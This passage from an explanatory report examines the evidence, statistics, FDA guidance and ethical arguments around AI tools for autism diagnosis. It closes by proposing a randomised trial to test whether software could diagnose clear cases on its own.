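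The draft is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the coming year. If the draft becomes final as written, a doctor should find it easier to see that a device's evidence came from six specialist centres, but she would still have to read the label, and the maker could still sell her the device.

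### Clinicians with and without the tool

Researchers can measure what a tool adds in two practical ways. In the cheaper design, each clinician records a diagnosis, sees the tool's result and records a second diagnosis, and independent experts then assess the child. The researchers can count how many errors the result corrected and how many it introduced. But recording a first diagnosis may make a clinician think harder, or defend her opinion more stubbornly, than she would in ordinary practice.

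A randomised trial avoids this by giving the result to some clinicians and withholding it from others, as AQUA did. It costs more, and if the tool changes how a practice works, researchers may need to randomise whole practices so that clinicians in one group do not pick up habits from the other. The cheaper design is a sensible first step, because a tool that fails at that stage does not justify a large trial.

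The FDA's draft guidance includes recommendations on how and when the performance of the "human-device team" should affect a study's design, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The case for testing the team is strong for autism aids, because a study of the device alone tests a use that the label rules out.

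### What reporting standards can do

Two international checklists set out what researchers should report. One of them, STARD-AI, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed it with more than 240 experts and other interested people, and describe it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist, including how the researchers handled their datasets and whether they considered bias and fairness. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also includes an item on the test's intended use and its place in the clinic's workflow. Researchers who completed that item honestly would have to make clear whether an app was for screening or diagnosis.

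DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the next stage, when clinicians first use decision-support software with real patients. It has 17 reporting items specific to AI and ten general ones. Among other things, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. The Missouri study belongs at this stage because it was an early test of whether doctors could fit Canvas Dx into their work.

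Neither checklist guarantees a sound study. The Korean team that tested retinal photographs reported that the two groups sat in different rooms. The design was still flawed, but the disclosure let critics spot the problem within months. A reporting standard can't be expected to do much more than that. Albitar and colleagues ask for stronger evidence across digital mental health. They want trials of the version on sale, with suitable comparators, longer follow-up and outcomes that matter to patients.

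### How many negative results are enough

Suppose a company wants to claim that at least 97% of its device's negative results are correct. If the true figure were exactly 97%, the chance that *n* negative results would all be correct is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times. To support the claim with 95% confidence (one-sided, because only a lower figure would matter), that chance must be no more than 5%:

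0.97ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.97 = 98.4

The company therefore needs 99 negative results if all are correct, and more if any are wrong. The last column shows how many children a trial would need if only 13% got a negative result, as in the Canvas Dx trial.

| Wrong negative results | Negative results needed | Children in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | about 740 |
| 1 | 157 | about 1,170 |
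| 2 | 208 | about 1,550 |

In the Canvas Dx trial, 56 of 57 negative results (98%) were correct, but the data support a claim of only about 92% with the same confidence. As many as one negative result in 12 could therefore be wrong. The true error rate may be lower, but the trial was too small to show that.

Even 99 negative results would be risky for the company, because a device that was really right 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right. Around 300 negative results, with up to four errors allowed, would raise its chance of success to roughly 80%. At the Canvas Dx trial's rate of negative results, that would require testing more than 2,200 children.

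The 97% target also means little unless we know what share of the children tested are autistic. In routine screening, a test that gave every child a negative result would be right 96.8% of the time, because 3.2% of the children are autistic.

### Results for girls, minority families and children with other conditions

An average can hide a tool that works badly for some children. The evidence so far is thin for nearly every group.

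| Group | Evidence so far | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | Canvas Dx positives were correct for 12 of 20 girls and 51 of 58 boys; EarliTec acknowledged differences by sex | How much of the gap comes from the device |
| Black children | SenseToKnow wrongly flagged 13 of 28 neurotypical Black toddlers and 44 of 255 white ones | Whether the gap persists in a larger group, and why |
| Families with little English | The Canvas Dx trial, AQUA and the home video test for ages three to five excluded them | Accuracy with an interpreter or a translated questionnaire |
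| Children with ADHD | SenseToKnow's group averages were linked to autism and not to ADHD | Accuracy for an individual child |
| Children with epilepsy or genetic conditions | The Canvas Dx trial excluded both; EarliPoint's trial in older children excluded known genetic disorders and uncontrolled seizures | Almost everything |
| Children who speak fluently | Remote clinicians were unsure about 52% of them, against 28% of those with less speech | Whether software does better |

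With 12 of 20 positive results in girls correct, the true share that are correct could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. About 100 positive results in girls would narrow that to roughly ten points either way, but at the Canvas Dx trial's rate, getting them would take about 2,100 children. Deliberately recruiting more girls would reduce that number, and the same approach would help in studying children from minority groups or with other conditions.

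If the experts who make the reference diagnoses overlook some autistic girls, software trained on those diagnoses will too, and a larger sample won't correct the bias. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* covers a study of 4,550 toddlers in which the ADOS did not measure autistic difficulties equally well in girls and boys. In another study, of 231 referred children, parents' reports of repetitive behaviour predicted an autism diagnosis less strongly in girls than in boys, while emotional and behavioural problems predicted it more strongly.

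ADHD creates a similar problem. In a study of 2,212 autistic people by Kentrou and colleagues, children who already had an ADHD diagnosis were diagnosed with autism an average of 1.8 years later than those who did not. The delay was 2.6 years for girls and 1.5 for boys. Trials could reduce the bias by using assessors experienced with girls and with ADHD, and by reassessing after a few years the children they ruled out.

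### Checks after each algorithm change

All these results describe one version of the software. The FDA's final guidance on advance plans like Cognoa's, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains what such a plan must contain and when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Device rules also require a new identifier for each new version or model. Researchers and clinics should record that identifier with every result so that others can tell which algorithm made which mistakes.

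A maker can easily test an update on the recordings from its original trial. But if it tests every update on the same 425 children, it will gradually select changes that suit those children, so each substantial change also needs testing on some new children. When a change moves the thresholds, the maker should also publish accuracy for each subgroup at the new thresholds, as the FDA's draft guidance recommends.

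Clinics can watch for some warning signs without reference diagnoses, such as a sudden rise in positive results or in indeterminate results among girls. To measure accuracy, someone has to independently assess a random sample of children, including some with negative results, who would otherwise not be followed up. This may be necessary even if the software never changes, because the conditions in which it is used do. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's interest in changes to a device's inputs or context of use. EarliPoint's move beyond specialist centres is a change in context of use.

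Systems built on general-purpose AI models are a further complication because the company that supplies the model may update it without involving the device maker. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants ideas on how makers can detect and respond to such updates. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is closely monitored afterwards. This approach suits autism badly because it works best when mistakes are discovered soon, and a wrong autism diagnosis may go unnoticed for years.

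### The case for letting software decide clear cases

The FDA's discussion paper classifies software by how autonomously it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that diagnosed autism without a clinician would rank near the top for autonomy. The paper does not specify how much evidence each level of autonomy and risk would require.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is only a request for comments, so the existing label requirement for autism aids still rules out such a product.

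There is still a serious argument for allowing it. Children in parts of England wait three years for an assessment. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* (Washington and Wall, 2023) cites an estimate that 84% of American counties lack diagnostic and treatment resources for autism, and links late diagnosis to poorer mental health. Wall founded Cognoa. Without software, many families would wait a year or more for any assessment.

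Experts can be wrong too. Specialists in Cognoa's trial disagreed at first about one child in five, so it would be unfair to require software to be perfect. Some children's autism is also easy to recognize. In the Indiana study, experts confirmed all 57 cases in which both the clinician and the eye tracker had indicated autism. If software could settle cases like these, specialists would have more time for the difficult ones. And a doctor with little experience who signs whatever the software reports only appears to be checking it.

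General medical AI has become very good at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against the physicians' 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier *Science* study included actual emergency department cases, on which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

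### What the simulated cases leave out

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the Microsoft cases were simulations and that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The physicians were also generalists, whereas specialists would normally handle cases that hard. These limits are ordinary for an early study, and a planned hospital study may address them, but the difficulties with autism are harder to resolve.

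In a simulated case, someone has already examined the patient, and the system receives accurate findings and test results on request. In autism, producing the findings is most of the diagnostic work. A clinician has to notice that a child looked at the toy instead of at her, try again in a different way and decide whether the child's response meant anything. Washington and Wall wrote in 2023 that software could not yet assess behaviours such as sharing excitement, which are among the best predictors of autism. Current models do better, but when ASDchat was used to observe children directly, its AUC for telling autism from other developmental conditions was only 0.72.

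A correct diagnosis can also be incomplete. More than half of the autistic toddlers in the study by Klaiman and colleagues had a further developmental condition, which software that identified only autism would miss. The software might also lack information about a recent bereavement, a second language at home or a hearing test that the family missed.

Clinicians can also be held responsible for their diagnoses. They can explain their reasons, hear parents' objections, change their minds and answer to a professional body if they were careless. A company can offer an appeal and accept legal liability, but someone competent has to hear the appeal, so a clinician is still needed. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" for generative AI. It would be reasonable to include exams if they tested the software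 on live children as well as written cases. Besides passing exams, doctors train under supervision before they work alone.

Long waits are a strong reason to change the assessment process, but not necessarily to remove the clinician. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* describes a service that reorganised its assessments and trained its staff. The time from referral to the family hearing the outcome fell from 270 days to 122.5, and the ratio of boys to girls among those identified fell from 5.6 to 2.7. These figures come from a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed. Even so, no autism software has been shown to cut waiting times by as much in a controlled comparison.

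### Autistic people's views

Better research could answer some of autistic people's published objections to automated diagnosis, such as the criticisms of the Korean retinal study on Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, a site that publishes autistic writers. But no research could answer the site's later objection, in its response to Uta Frith, that autism cannot be quantified at all.

The second position is hard to defend in full while schools and insurers require a yes or no, because clinicians already count symptoms to give one. But it is right that accuracy figures don't capture how a diagnosis, or being told "no", can change how a person understands her own life.

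An interview study by Friedman and colleagues, also covered in *Systematic Review of Autism in Women*, included six women and gender-diverse adults who considered themselves autistic but had no formal diagnosis. The participants described self-diagnosis as a way to accept themselves, but also spoke of masking their difficulties, going without formal support and doubting themselves when others did not believe them. The study was not about software, and six people are too few to represent everyone. Still, a negative score from an AI tool could easily give others another reason to disbelieve them, especially if nobody was there to explain how often the tool is wrong.

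Toddlers cannot say what they want from an assessment, and their parents may not want what the children will want as adults. So autistic adults should help choose which outcomes any trial measures, including how families receive the result and whether the help that follows is welcome.

### A trial that could vindicate autonomous diagnosis

The most convincing study would begin by having every referred child take the software's test and see a specialist for assessment, with nobody seeing the software's results. The researchers would use these data to set a threshold for "clear" cases and confirm it with new children. At first, only positive results should count as clear, because they give children access to help, while a negative result may prevent a child from getting it. Today's devices would probably fail at this stage, since 15 of the 78 positive results in the Canvas Dx trial were wrong.

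If a tool passed, the researchers would randomly assign the next children with clear positive results to one of three groups:

1. The family receives the software's diagnosis at once, and support begins.
2. The child waits for a specialist in the usual way.
3. Support begins at once according to the child's needs, and the child keeps her place in the queue for a specialist.

After a year, specialists who did not know which group each child was in would assess all the children for autism and other conditions. The researchers would compare the groups' wrong diagnoses, missed conditions, communication and everyday skills, and families' experiences. They would also check whether the remaining children on the waiting list were seen sooner.

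The third group matters most. If children in the first group did better than those who waited, but no better than those who got help without a diagnosis, the benefit would have come from the early support. Health services could then provide that support without giving software the final decision. If the first group did better than both other groups, with no more errors than specialist teams make, the case for letting software diagnose clear cases alone would be very strong.
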